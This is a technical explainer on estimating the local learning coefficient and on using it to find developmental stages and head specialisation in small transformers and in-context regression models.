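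The inverse temperature β sets how close to the minimum the samples lie. The coefficient is defined in the limit as the loss tolerance goes to zero, and a larger *n*β approximates that limit more closely. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log *n*, as theory recommends. With a million examples, *n*β is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 nats gives an estimate of 72.

A multiplier that large requires tiny steps, and noise from the batches can then overwhelm the noise added deliberately. Hoogland and colleagues therefore replaced *n* with the batch size in this formula. For the language model, with batches of 100, *n*β was about 21.7. The samples then reach losses much further above the checkpoint's, so the estimate describes the loss landscape on a coarser scale.

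The localisation must be strong enough to keep the sampler from moving to a better solution, where the loss is lower than at the starting point and the estimate can become negative. If it is too strong, it overwhelms the gradient and the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues recommend the weakest localisation that keeps the sampler from moving to a better solution.

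Burn-in is the early part of the run. The run starts at the checkpoint's own loss, so including these steps would lower the average. Lau and colleagues run the sampler until the recorded loss is flat, and warn that even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate of the coefficient. In their tests on networks with known coefficients, they discarded the first 90% of every run. Hoogland and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps for their regression model.

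Following a network through training requires estimator settings that work at every checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues tried a grid of settings on final checkpoints, then tested the chosen ones on some earlier checkpoints, because settings that behave well at the end can diverge earlier. They also reused the same random numbers at each checkpoint, which made the curve of estimates smoother without changing its overall shape.

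### How the reading depends on the settings

For a purely quadratic loss, the effect of these settings has an exact formula, which Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use as a reference. Let *r* be the sampling radius, the typical distance the pull alone would allow in each direction, so that γ = 1/*r*². Along a direction with curvature μ, the loss is ½μ*u*². The samples then have a variance of *r*²/(1 + τ*r*²μ) in that direction. Putting this into the average loss, multiplying by τ and adding up the directions gives

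$$\hat\lambda = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{2(1+s_i)}, \qquad s_i = \tau r^2\mu_i$$

A direction contributes nearly 1/2 if its curvature is well above 1/(τ*r*²) and almost nothing if it is well below. A network with three parameters and curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.001 has a true coefficient of 1.5, because all three directions are quadratic.

| τ*r*² | From μ = 10 | From μ = 1 | From μ = 0.001 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
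| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.45 |

The same network gives 1.04 or 1.45 depending on the settings, so an estimate means little without them, and comparisons between checkpoints need the same settings throughout. Even with fixed settings, the estimate can change while the true coefficient stays the same. Suppose the weakest curvature grows from 0.001 to 0.01 between two checkpoints. At τ*r*² = 100, its contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.25, although the true coefficient is still 1.5. The estimate responds to steepness, which the definition leaves out. This may help detect changes, since a mechanism that grows stronger could raise the estimate, but the rise would not mean that the network had gained a new constrained direction.

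Real losses are not purely quadratic, so Ji and colleagues evaluate the quadratic approximation on the same samples to measure how much of an estimate comes from the rest of the loss. The approximation also fails if the samples move too far from the trained weights. In a language model with a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that the usual localisation let each weight move by several times its own size.

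### Tests against known answers

Researchers can check the estimator only on networks whose true coefficient they know, which excludes most networks. Deep linear networks are the main exception. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network multiplies its input by the product of those matrices. Many combinations of matrices give the same product, which makes the parameters highly degenerate. The smallest example computes *w*₂*w*₁*x*. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to *w*₁²*w*₂², which has a coefficient of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 2. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest coefficient among the optimal solutions of a deep linear network of any size.

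Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and found that their estimates closely matched this formula across the whole range. The estimates were also accurate at points reached by gradient descent. The largest networks needed a smaller step size and 50,000 sampling steps instead of 10,000, and some sampling runs diverged.

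Hitchcock and Hoogland point out a problem with this test. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among the optimal solutions, but Lau and colleagues measured the coefficient at a random optimal solution, where it could be higher. The new benchmark uses points whose coefficients are known exactly. Some are "special" points, the most degenerate solutions a network has, in networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Others are "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate. Finding the true coefficient at a generic point takes so much computation that these tests stop at around 10,000 parameters.

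They compared five samplers, all of which could produce estimates that were right on average at some step size. With plain SGLD, however, many runs diverged at the step sizes that gave the right average. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two variants that adapt the step for each parameter, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. In the larger networks, they also ranked pairs of networks correctly over a wider range. Correct ranking matters more for tracking training than accurate absolute values.

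The errors depend on how degenerate the point is. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic points but gave values that were too low at special ones, so it could exaggerate the fall in the coefficient if a network moves to a much more degenerate solution during training. The two adaptive samplers instead overestimated at generic points, for reasons that Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain.

They also compared plain SGLD with RMSPropSGLD on attention heads in a four-layer transformer. Nobody knows the true coefficients for these heads, so they could only check whether the estimates were consistent. RMSPropSGLD gave steadier curves over training. It failed outright when its step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate without warning.

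These tests are reassuring about size, but deep linear networks cover only part of the problem. Their coefficient always equals half the number of dimensions that the constraints remove from the set of solutions. In other networks it can be lower, and the benchmark never tests such a case. For *u*⁴, for example, the single solution *u* = 0 removes one dimension, but the coefficient is 1/4. There is also no theorem guaranteeing that the samplers work. The standard convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this assumption fails for deep linear networks with more than one layer.

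### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition applies at a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training is usually still on a slope. The sampler then tends to drift downhill, so the average loss can be lower than at the checkpoint. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the case of a perfectly straight slope with no curvature. If *g* is the gradient, the expected estimate is

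$$\hat\lambda = -\tau^2 r^2 \lVert g\rVert^2$$

With τ = 1,000, *r* = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.01, this is −1, enough to cancel the contribution of two fully constrained directions. A rise in the estimate early in training may therefore be partly due to a shrinking gradient.

Cai measured how large the effect can be in five small networks trained to classify MNIST digits. After one epoch, the standard estimate averaged about −3,160. It became positive only between epochs 8 and 9, then reached 253 at epoch 40 and 373 at epoch 100. The estimate also depends on the baseline. At epoch 40, replacing the checkpoint's loss with the lowest loss along the sampler's path gave 117, and using the lowest loss from the final checkpoint's path gave 503. Between epochs 40 and 100, the standard estimate rose while both alternatives fell.

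Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they apply the estimator where the theory does not define the coefficient, and they give three reasons for doing so. Lau and colleagues had shown that the estimator gives the right value for a nearby minimum when applied to trained parameters. Chen and colleagues had found in 2023 that it gives reliable results throughout the training of small autoencoders. Finally, Hoogland and colleagues' own estimates were stable throughout training when the localisation was strong enough.

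None of this fully answers the objection. Lau and colleagues trained their deep linear networks for 50,000 steps before measuring, so those points were probably close to minima. An estimate can also be stable but wrong. Strong localisation reduces the slope error, which shrinks with *r*², but it also hides weak curvature. In the example above, halving the radius cuts the slope error from −1 to −0.25 and lowers the contribution of a direction with curvature 0.1 from 0.25 to 0.10.

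Another option is to change what the estimator measures. Ji and colleagues replace the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the checkpoint and those of the altered network, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the same divergence to estimate a local volume far from any minimum of the loss. Its method needs no artificial pull and fewer samples than SGLD. Both approaches measure how tightly the data constrain the network's present predictions, whether those predictions are good or bad. This may be more useful for detecting a change of mechanism, though the results are not directly comparable with estimates based on the loss.

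### Removing noise from small batches

Cai instead estimates λ from the variance of the loss. This needs no baseline, because a variance doesn't depend on the loss at the starting point. In the calculation that gave an average height of λ/τ, the variance of the height is λ/τ², so multiplying the variance of the loss by τ² also gives λ. Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 for losses computed on the full dataset.

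Small batches cause another problem. The recorded loss varies partly because the sampler moves and partly because each batch contains different examples, and multiplying the variance by τ² amplifies both effects. Cai's method separates them by evaluating several independent batches at each parameter setting the sampler visits. It measures the batch noise from the spread in loss between these batches and subtracts that noise's contribution from the total variance.

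Cai added artificial noise to each evaluation of the loss *u*², whose true coefficient is 0.5, with τ set to 10,000. The uncorrected variance gave an estimate of 6.83, and the corrected variance gave 0.58. Most of the remaining error comes from the sampler's finite steps, which would produce an estimate of about 0.55 even without noise.

The correction also changed the shape of the variance curve in the five MNIST networks. The uncorrected variance fell in all five from epoch 40 to epoch 100. The corrected variance reached its minimum between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 28–39% by epoch 100. Batch noise, which made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40, had hidden this rise.

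The meaning of the change of direction is less clear. The correction removes noise from the measured losses, but not errors in where the sampler goes or the effect of a slope. On a straight slope without curvature, the variance estimate is +τ²*r*²‖*g*‖², the same size as the error in the standard estimate but positive. The reversal disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the variation in the loss, so the rise may come from the slope and give no information about degeneracy. All the evidence on real data comes from one network design on one dataset, and Cai did not test whether the networks changed their mechanism at that point.

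### What one number cannot show

The estimate can differ between networks with nearly the same training loss. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum (how much of each update carries over to the next). Most runs reached a training loss near zero, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The true coefficients are unknown here, so only the comparison is informative. Because the estimate can vary with training settings, a difference between two runs with different settings need not mean that they learned different algorithms.

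A low coefficient doesn't mean that the algorithm is simple in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter *w* between 0 and 1 that mixes a simple function with a random lookup table:

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_{\text{simple}}(x) + (1-w^8) f_{\text{table}}(x)$$

The coefficient is 1/2 if the simple function is correct, with the solution at *w* = 1, and 1/16 if the table is correct, with the solution at *w* = 0, where *w*⁸ hardly changes. The table is the more complicated function, but many more of this model's parameter values come close to it. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that real networks behave more sensibly. Still, a falling estimate does not establish that a network has moved to a simpler method.

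Different loss landscapes can also have the same coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues compare *u*²*v*⁴ with (*u* − 1)²(*u*² + *v*²)⁴, which both have a coefficient of 1/4 at the origin. The minima of the first form two crossing lines through the origin, while in the second the origin is an isolated minimum. Two mechanisms could also have the same coefficient, and a network that switched between them would show no lasting change in it. The coefficient might change temporarily during the switch, but detecting this would require a checkpoint saved at that time.

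Changes in the estimate can also cancel. Suppose an old mechanism tightly constrains 300 directions and contributes 150 to the estimate. If a new mechanism gradually constrains 300 directions in other weights while the old weights become free at the same rate, the estimate could stay at 150 even though one mechanism has completely replaced the other. If the new mechanism formed before the old one decayed, the estimate would rise and then fall, which is easier to notice. Hoogland and colleagues use the plateaus between such changes to divide training into stages, but an exact cancellation would also produce a plateau. Measuring the coefficient for one attention head at a time could reveal the replacement, provided the two mechanisms use different heads.

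## Dividing the training of small transformers into stages

The estimator gives one number per checkpoint, so to find out when a network changed, researchers run it on many checkpoints and look at the resulting curve. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. This is the published version of the 2024 paper on the two-layer language model described earlier, with a more cautious title that replaces "Drives" with "and".

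One of the networks is that language model. The other has 51,717 parameters, in two layers with four attention heads each, and learns a regression task. Each input is a sequence of eight pairs (*x*, *y*). Every *x* is a list of four random numbers, and *y* follows a linear rule with some noise:

$$y = t_1x_1+t_2x_2+t_3x_3+t_4x_4+\text{noise}$$

The rule *t* differs in every sequence, so the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs. Researchers call this in-context learning. The loss is the squared error of the predicted *y*. Always answering zero gives an average loss of about 4.1, and no method can get below 0.125, the variance of the noise. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 256 new sequences each.

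### Placing the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues divide training wherever the coefficient curve pauses. They work in four steps.

1. Estimate the coefficient at a series of checkpoints.

2. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a smooth line through noisy points.

3. Compute the slope of this curve against the logarithm of the training step.

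4. Put a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero, or comes close to zero and then moves away again.

The slope crosses zero at a peak or a trough in the coefficient. The other condition detects pauses, where the curve rises, levels off and rises again without turning down. It requires a tolerance, the slope below which the curve counts as flat. Each pause produces only one boundary, at its flattest point.

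The logarithm is used because the coefficient changes more slowly late in training. In the language model, it rose by 22.5 between steps 900 and 6,500 and by 8.62 between steps 8,500 and 17,000, or by 4.0 and 1.0 per thousand steps. Per unit of log time, in which the step count grows by a factor of about 2.7, it rose by 11.4 and 12.4. The later rise is as steep as the earlier one on this scale, but on an ordinary time axis it could be mistaken for the start of a long plateau.

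The idea of dividing training where the local learning coefficient plateaus comes from Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning, in which more data can make the favoured solution jump to one with a lower loss and a higher coefficient. If training works similarly, the coefficient should stay steady while the network is near one solution and change while it moves to another. Hoogland and colleagues treat this as an analogy, because nobody has yet worked out how Bayesian learning relates to ordinary training.

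A program can place the boundaries without further judgement once someone has chosen the checkpoint spacing, amount of smoothing, time scale and tolerance, but the result depends on those choices. For example, a looser tolerance turns more slight pauses into boundaries.

### Five stages in the language model

The procedure gave five stages for the language model.

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in coefficient | What the model learned | End of stage clearly visible in the loss? |
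|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | bigram statistics | no |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common sequences of three and four tokens | no |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads | no |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads | no |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing identified | end of run |

The curve shows only the steps at which stages begin and end, so Hoogland and colleagues had to choose separate measurements for each kind of change to find out what the model was learning. For the first stage, they counted how often each token follows every other token in the training data and compared the model's predictions with those frequencies. The match was closest around step 900, when the model was within 0.3 nats of the best possible score.

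For the second stage, they collected 1,000 common sequences of each length and divided the loss on the last token by the average loss at the same position in ordinary text. The advantage on sequences of three and four tokens grew sharply during this stage. One example is "Linux", which the model's small vocabulary splits into "L", "in" and "ux". Without the division, a model that improves at everything would appear to be learning these sequences in particular.

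### How an induction head works

The third and fourth stages involve the induction circuit, which can be illustrated with a story about the Dursleys. The vocabulary splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "D", a model that uses only general word statistics would give "urs" a low probability. The induction circuit copies "urs" from the earlier mention by matching queries and keys in attention heads. At every position, a head computes a query, which encodes what to look for, and a key, which encodes what that position offers. The head gathers information mostly from earlier positions whose keys match the current query.

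1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and stores a tag there, recording that the preceding token was "D".

2. At the second "D", an induction head in the second layer computes a query that matches positions tagged with "D".

3. The key at the first "urs" contains that tag, so the induction head attends to it.

4. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

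At the second "urs", the model predicts "ley" by the same steps. The circuit needs two layers because the first head has to write the tag before the second head can search for it.

Hoogland and colleagues tested the heads on sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases are no help. For the previous-token heads, they measured how much attention goes to the token immediately before. For the induction heads, they repeated one token later in the sequence and measured how much attention goes back to the earlier occurrence. The previous-token score rose in two first-layer heads during stages 3 and 4, and the induction score rose in two second-layer heads during stage 4. They also subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. This difference fell during stage 4, so the model benefited more from a long text.

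The circuit began to form earlier than these scores suggest. Near the start of the second stage, the future induction heads were reading information written by first-layer heads, before any measured change in outputs or attention patterns. The circuit therefore formed over most of the first 17,000 steps, and the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 fall in the middle of that period.

### What the loss curve showed

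None of the boundaries between the language model's stages is clearly visible in its loss curve. Hoogland and colleagues do mention a noticeable bump in the loss after the small dip in the coefficient in stage 3, which might have led someone watching the loss closely to suspect a change. The loss fell in every stage, by 4.47 nats in total, so these changes are silent only in the sense that the loss doesn't mark where one ends and the next begins.

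Measuring the loss on better-chosen data can make the stages easier to see. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) examines the same run and shows that the loss on computer code accentuates the induction stage. Comparing the model's outputs with those of a transformer with no attention layers brings out the bigram stage, and comparing them with those of a one-layer transformer does the same for longer sequences. But researchers have to suspect which change to look for before they can choose such a comparison.

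Stages are easier to see when the task contains only one kind of pattern. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) describes transformers that learn sequences in which the last few tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. Their test loss has long plateaus at values that match the losses of simpler predictors, which use fewer preceding tokens. The paper shows that these simpler solutions are points where the gradient can vanish, which would explain why training slows near them. Natural text contains many patterns that a model learns at different times, so the plateaus probably blur together.

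### The regression model and its loss of robustness

The regression model's curve also divides into five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in coefficient | What changed | End of stage clearly visible in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | answers close to zero | yes |
| 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | in-context learning | yes |
| 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | worse on large inputs, some weights shrink to zero | no |
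| 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | more weights shrink to zero | no |
| 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | nothing identified | end of run |

Zero is the best answer for a network that can't yet use the earlier pairs, because the rules average out to zero. In this respect the first stage resembles the language model's bigram stage. During the second stage, the network learned to infer the rule. Early in that stage, its predictions improved for the first pairs in a sequence but temporarily got worse for later ones.

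Hoogland and colleagues traced the model's late decline on unusually large inputs by multiplying the variance of the inputs by a factor *g*. Between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, well after the boundary at step 40,000, performance got worse for *g* above roughly 3, where the inputs are typically about 1.8 times their normal size. Performance kept improving for rules with unusually large numbers in *t*, so the decline was specific to the inputs.

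At the same time, many weights in the network's final normalisation layer fell to zero. This layer rescales the 64 numbers that the network holds at each position and multiplies each by a learned weight. When such a weight reaches zero, the later weights that act on that number have much less effect, or none. The network's prediction came to depend on only a handful of the 64 numbers. In the fourth stage, the collapse spread to earlier normalisation layers. Training used no weight decay or dropout, so nothing explicitly rewarded smaller weights.

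The collapse could explain at least part of the fall in the coefficient. If each freed parameter lowers the coefficient by 1/2, the fall of 56.4 over the two stages would correspond to freeing about 113 of the 51,717 parameters. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that the collapse explains the whole fall. The weights only approach zero, nobody knows how small they must be to count as unused, and something else may have contributed.

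### How far to trust the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. All five regression runs went through the same five stages, with little variation. All five language-model runs went through the same first four stages, but in three of them the fifth stage split in two. The estimates are noisy late in training, and the researchers draw no conclusions from the split.

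The evidence for the language model's third stage is weaker. The stage is identified by a fall of 1.57 in the local learning coefficient, which rose by 57.7 over the run. Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way, and the third stage was missing in some of them, which may be because they used different estimator settings. On the original run, their settings moved the third stage to steps 5,500–8,000 for some kinds of text and flattened the dip for others. They attribute these shifts mainly to the settings. A shift of 1,000 steps is about 100 million tokens of training, so the stage boundaries are much less precise than the spacing of the checkpoints suggests. Cai recommends recomputing such curves at several localisation radii and relying on the features that persist.

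A one-layer language model also matched bigram statistics best at step 900, but this was its second stage boundary. Its local learning coefficient had already peaked at about step 400 and then fallen, and the researchers did not investigate why. If the same change in behaviour can mark the end of the first stage in one network and of the second in another, we can infer little from a stage's number about what the network has learned.

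Measures based on curvature revealed fewer boundaries than the coefficient did. In the regression model, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue revealed only one of the four. Curvature also moved in the opposite direction to the coefficient for long stretches, falling from about step 20,000 while the coefficient still rose, and rising from about step 120,000 while the coefficient fell. In the language model, Wang and colleagues found that the Hessian trace marked the boundaries at 900 and 8,500 but missed the one at 6,500. The trace of the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly small changes of each parameter affect the predictions, gave a similar but noisier curve. The Hessian trace is easier to tune than SGLD and works differently, yet it agrees with part of the coefficient curve, so the stages are unlikely to be purely an artefact of SGLD. Wang and colleagues also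 tried to measure the Hessian's rank, but the results were inconclusive.

Both models have a fifth stage with no known cause. In the language model it covers 33,000 of the 50,000 steps, and the loss falls by 0.34 nats, almost twice as much as in the third stage, so the model was clearly still learning something. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study that uses the same stages, still lists the main changes in this one as undetermined. This is a problem for a detector, because an unexplained movement in the curve may be a real change that nobody has found or the slow growth of existing mechanisms.

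Falls in the coefficient are hard to interpret. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall in the language model's third stage may come from interactions between heads, but they did not establish this. Watanabe's free energy formula, which balances the loss against the coefficient, favours a lower coefficient when the loss stays the same, but there is still no full theory of why networks move toward a lower coefficient during training.

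The coefficient curve can also miss changes. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus in the coefficient. A small mechanism that matters for safety could change entirely within a stage, so a smooth curve does not show that the mechanisms stayed the same.

The main evidence that the stages are meaningful is that they coincide with changes in the model's structure and behaviour. This is suggestive, but the researchers chose measurements to detect changes they already had reason to expect, such as the formation of induction heads, which earlier work had described. Many of these measurements also change over thousands of steps, so some would overlap with a stage boundary wherever it was placed. Hoogland and colleagues say a causal link remains to be shown. One test would be to prevent the normalisation weights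 from collapsing and see whether the local learning coefficient still falls.

None of the stages has been shown to replace one mechanism with another either. The induction circuit formed while the model could still predict common sequences, and nobody measured how much the model relied on the older mechanisms as the new one grew. The regression model's loss of robustness comes closer, but it is a change in behaviour, and nobody identified the algorithm behind it.

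### One head, or one kind of data

A single number for the whole network can't show where a change happened. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict the measurement to part of the network, to one kind of data, or to both, and call the result the refined coefficient. Let *v* be the weights of one attention head and *u*\* all the others, which stay fixed at their trained values. SGLD then moves only *v*, and the estimate is

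$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\,\text{average of } L'_n(u^*,v) - L'_n(u^*,v^*)\right]$$

where *L*′ is the loss on whatever data the researcher chooses. Refined coefficients don't add up to the coefficient of the whole network. For the loss (*u* + *v*)², the whole has a coefficient of 1/2, but so does each parameter alone, because the other one can no longer compensate for its changes. A head's refined coefficient therefore measures how tightly the loss constrains it while the rest of the network stays as it is.

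Wang and colleagues followed all 16 heads of the language model, which they first sorted by function without using the coefficient. For each head, they replaced its output with its average value, found the 1,000 tokens from 100,000 sampled texts whose loss rose most, and checked what kind of pattern those tokens completed. The heads fell into four families: two previous-token heads, two induction heads, one head that attends mostly to the current token, and eleven "multigram" heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that need not be adjacent, such as "prevent … from".

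The refined local learning coefficient curves of the attention heads start out alike and then separate. When a standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by similarity, the groups matched the families of heads. Within the second layer, heads that follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with lower refined coefficients than heads that had memorised more multigrams.

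The grouping was not fully automatic, since Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at the curves, and the usual scores for judging clusters were of little use with only eight heads per layer. Better evidence is that groups fitted to the first run also sorted most of the heads in three other runs correctly. The mistakes included one previous-token head that was grouped with the current-token head.

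The two induction heads finished with almost equal refined coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. As they expected, ablating it did the most harm on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. The code-based curves also showed that this head developed several thousand steps after the other, within a period that appears as a single stage in the whole-network curve. Ablating each head in turn confirmed this order.

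Ablation alone recovered many of the same families and usually takes less compute. It picked out one unusual first-layer head more clearly than the refined coefficient did, but was worse at separating one induction head and the current-token head from the rest. Ablation overwrites a head's output, while the refined coefficient measures the effect of small changes in its weights.

### Heads that changed their job

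The multigram heads come closest to a case of replacement. A single head can memorise simple multigrams, but more complex ones may need heads in both layers to work together. Wang and colleagues suspected that this coordination would displace some of the simpler patterns individual heads had learned.

To test this, they needed data with only the simple patterns, so they used the predictions of a separately trained one-layer transformer. They replaced the usual loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those predictions and the two-layer model's. The refined coefficient then measures how much a head's weights matter for what a one-layer model can predict. Early in training, each head's curve for this coefficient was similar to its ordinary refined curve. From about the third stage, it declined relative to the ordinary curve in every head. The decline was especially large in the first-layer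 multigram heads, where it began while the second-layer curves were still rising.

Wang and colleagues then used ablation to compare what the heads did at steps 8,500 and 50,000. They number layers and heads from zero, so 0:7 is the last head in the first layer.

- At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By step 50,000, head 1:0 had taken over this job, in which it had no visible part earlier. Head 0:0 still completed words such as "Santiago".

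- Head 0:7 at first helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end these were no longer among the tokens it affected most, and it mainly supported bracket matching.

- Head 0:7 also helped finish comparisons of the form "more … than" early on, and head 1:1 later took over.

Head 1:5 matches brackets directly. On artificial sentences with nested brackets, Wang and colleagues removed the contribution of the first-layer multigram heads to the input of 1:5, leaving the rest of the computation intact. This raised the loss from about the time when the first-layer heads appeared, based on the refined coefficients, to be changing roles. On sentences without nested brackets, the same intervention raised the loss somewhat in the fourth stage but only slightly by the end of training. The first-layer heads had therefore become part of a two-layer circuit that helps mainly with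 the harder cases.

Whether this is a replacement depends on the pattern. For nested brackets, a new circuit formed, but there is no evidence that an older one handled them before. For "years ago", one head clearly took over from another, but both may just output a memorised phrase. If so, the algorithm moved to a different head without changing, much as heads changed places in Pythia. The case of "more … than" is similar. For "Fitzgerald", the old head's contribution faded, but Wang and colleagues did not identify what replaced it.

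The ablation evidence is also limited because it compares two checkpoints and covers only the tokens whose predictions worsen most when a head is removed. A token can drop off that list because the head now matters more for other tokens, even if it still matters as much for this one. Demonstrating a replacement would require ablating the old head and the two-layer circuit separately, on the same tokens throughout training. The present evidence indicates a partial handover between heads and the formation of a new circuit.

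The refined coefficient helped to find the replacement. The whole-network curve has a boundary at about the right time, but Hoogland and colleagues had already associated that stage with previous-token heads, and nothing in the curve indicated a second change. The refined curves drew attention to the first-layer multigram heads, which had looked like ordinary memorisers when ablated at the end of training. But Wang and colleagues chose the data for the decisive curve because they already suspected that simple patterns were being displaced.

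## A transformer that moves from ridge regression to memorised tasks

When heads in the small language model changed function, nobody could write down the algorithms before and after. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll and colleagues (2025) chose a task with two good solutions, each short enough to write as a formula, so researchers can compare a network's predictions with both.

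The task is a variant of the in-context regression from the previous section. Each sequence contains 16 pairs (*x*, *y*). Every *x* is a list of eight random numbers, and *y* = *t*·*x* plus noise of variance 0.125, where *t* is a hidden rule of eight numbers. Hoogland and colleagues drew a new rule for every sequence, whereas Carroll and colleagues drew *M* rules before training and picked one at random for each training sequence. The design comes from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), which calls *M* the task diversity.

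### Two ways to infer the rule

Ridge regression works for any rule. It looks for the *t* that best fits the pairs so far, with a small penalty on large values. If *X* holds the earlier inputs as rows, *Y* holds the earlier answers and σ² is the noise variance, the estimate is

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

No method has a lower average error when every sequence has a fresh rule drawn from a standard bell curve.

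The other solution requires the *M* training rules to be stored in the network's weights. It checks how badly each stored rule fits the pairs so far and takes an average of the rules, weighted towards those that fit well:

$$\hat t_{\text{discrete}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-S_m/2\sigma^2}\, t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-S_m/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad S_m = \sum_i (y_i - t_m\cdot x_i)^2$$

Carroll and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or discrete predictor. No method has a lower average error on sequences that use the training rules.

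A version of the task in which each rule is one number instead of eight shows the difference. Suppose the training rules are *t* = 1 and *t* = −1, and the first pair is *x* = 1, *y* = 0.6. Ridge estimates 0.6/1.125 = 0.53. The discrete predictor gives almost all its weight to *t* = 1 and estimates 1.00, which is right if the sequence comes from a training rule. Now suppose the true rule is 0.5, which is not a training rule, and the network sees ten pairs with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5. Ridge estimates 0.49. The discrete predictor still estimates 1.00, and more such pairs would only increase its weight on *t* = 1.

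On training rules, the two predictors differ mainly near the start of a sequence. Determining eight unknown numbers takes at least eight pairs, even without noise, but a few pairs are enough to identify one rule out of 100. The error at the last position alone would hardly separate the two predictors, so Carroll and colleagues counted the error at all 16 positions.

### What happened at each task diversity

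Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers, with *M* ranging from 1 to 32,768 plus one network that received a fresh rule every time (*M* = ∞). Each had two layers, four attention heads per layer and about 2.65 million parameters, and all started from the same initial weights. Each network trained for 150,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step and no weight decay. The researchers measured out-of-distribution loss on sequences with freshly drawn rules.

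| *M* | Step with the lowest out-of-distribution loss | Closest match at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | discrete predictor |
| 64 | 9,200 | discrete predictor |
| 128 | 14,700 | discrete predictor |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
| 362 | 28,300 | ridge |
| 32,768 | 150,000 | ridge |

For *M* from 16 to 128, the out-of-distribution loss first fell towards that of ridge and then rose to that of the discrete predictor, so the networks approached a general method and then moved away from it. The loss dipped only partially for *M* = 6 or 8 and rose only partially for 182 or 256. Networks with *M* of 362 or more moved to ridge and stayed there.

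*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) had already reported this pattern, which it describes as forgetting. With 256 rules, the network agreed with ridge at every sequence length when its out-of-distribution loss was lowest, then later settled between the two predictors. The effect persisted across changes in model size and learning rate.

Carroll and colleagues' evidence for two algorithms is behavioural, because they compared predictions and did not trace the circuits. They say it is unclear whether the networks follow either formula on all inputs.

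### Following all the networks at once

Carroll and colleagues compared the networks' paths using joint trajectory principal component analysis, which they adapted from molecular biology and neuroscience. It compresses thousands of predictions per checkpoint into a few numbers that can be plotted.

1. Take 512 fixed sequences that all use one rule, a rule that every finite training set contains.

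2. Run every saved checkpoint of every network on them and record the 16 predictions for each sequence. Each checkpoint becomes a list of 512 × 16 = 8,192 numbers.

3. Stack the lists from all 24 networks into one table. With 2,203 checkpoints per network, it has about 53,000 rows.

4. Find the direction in which the rows differ most. This is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining difference at right angles to the first, and so on.

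5. Compute each checkpoint's position along these directions and join the positions in order of training. Each network then traces a curve.

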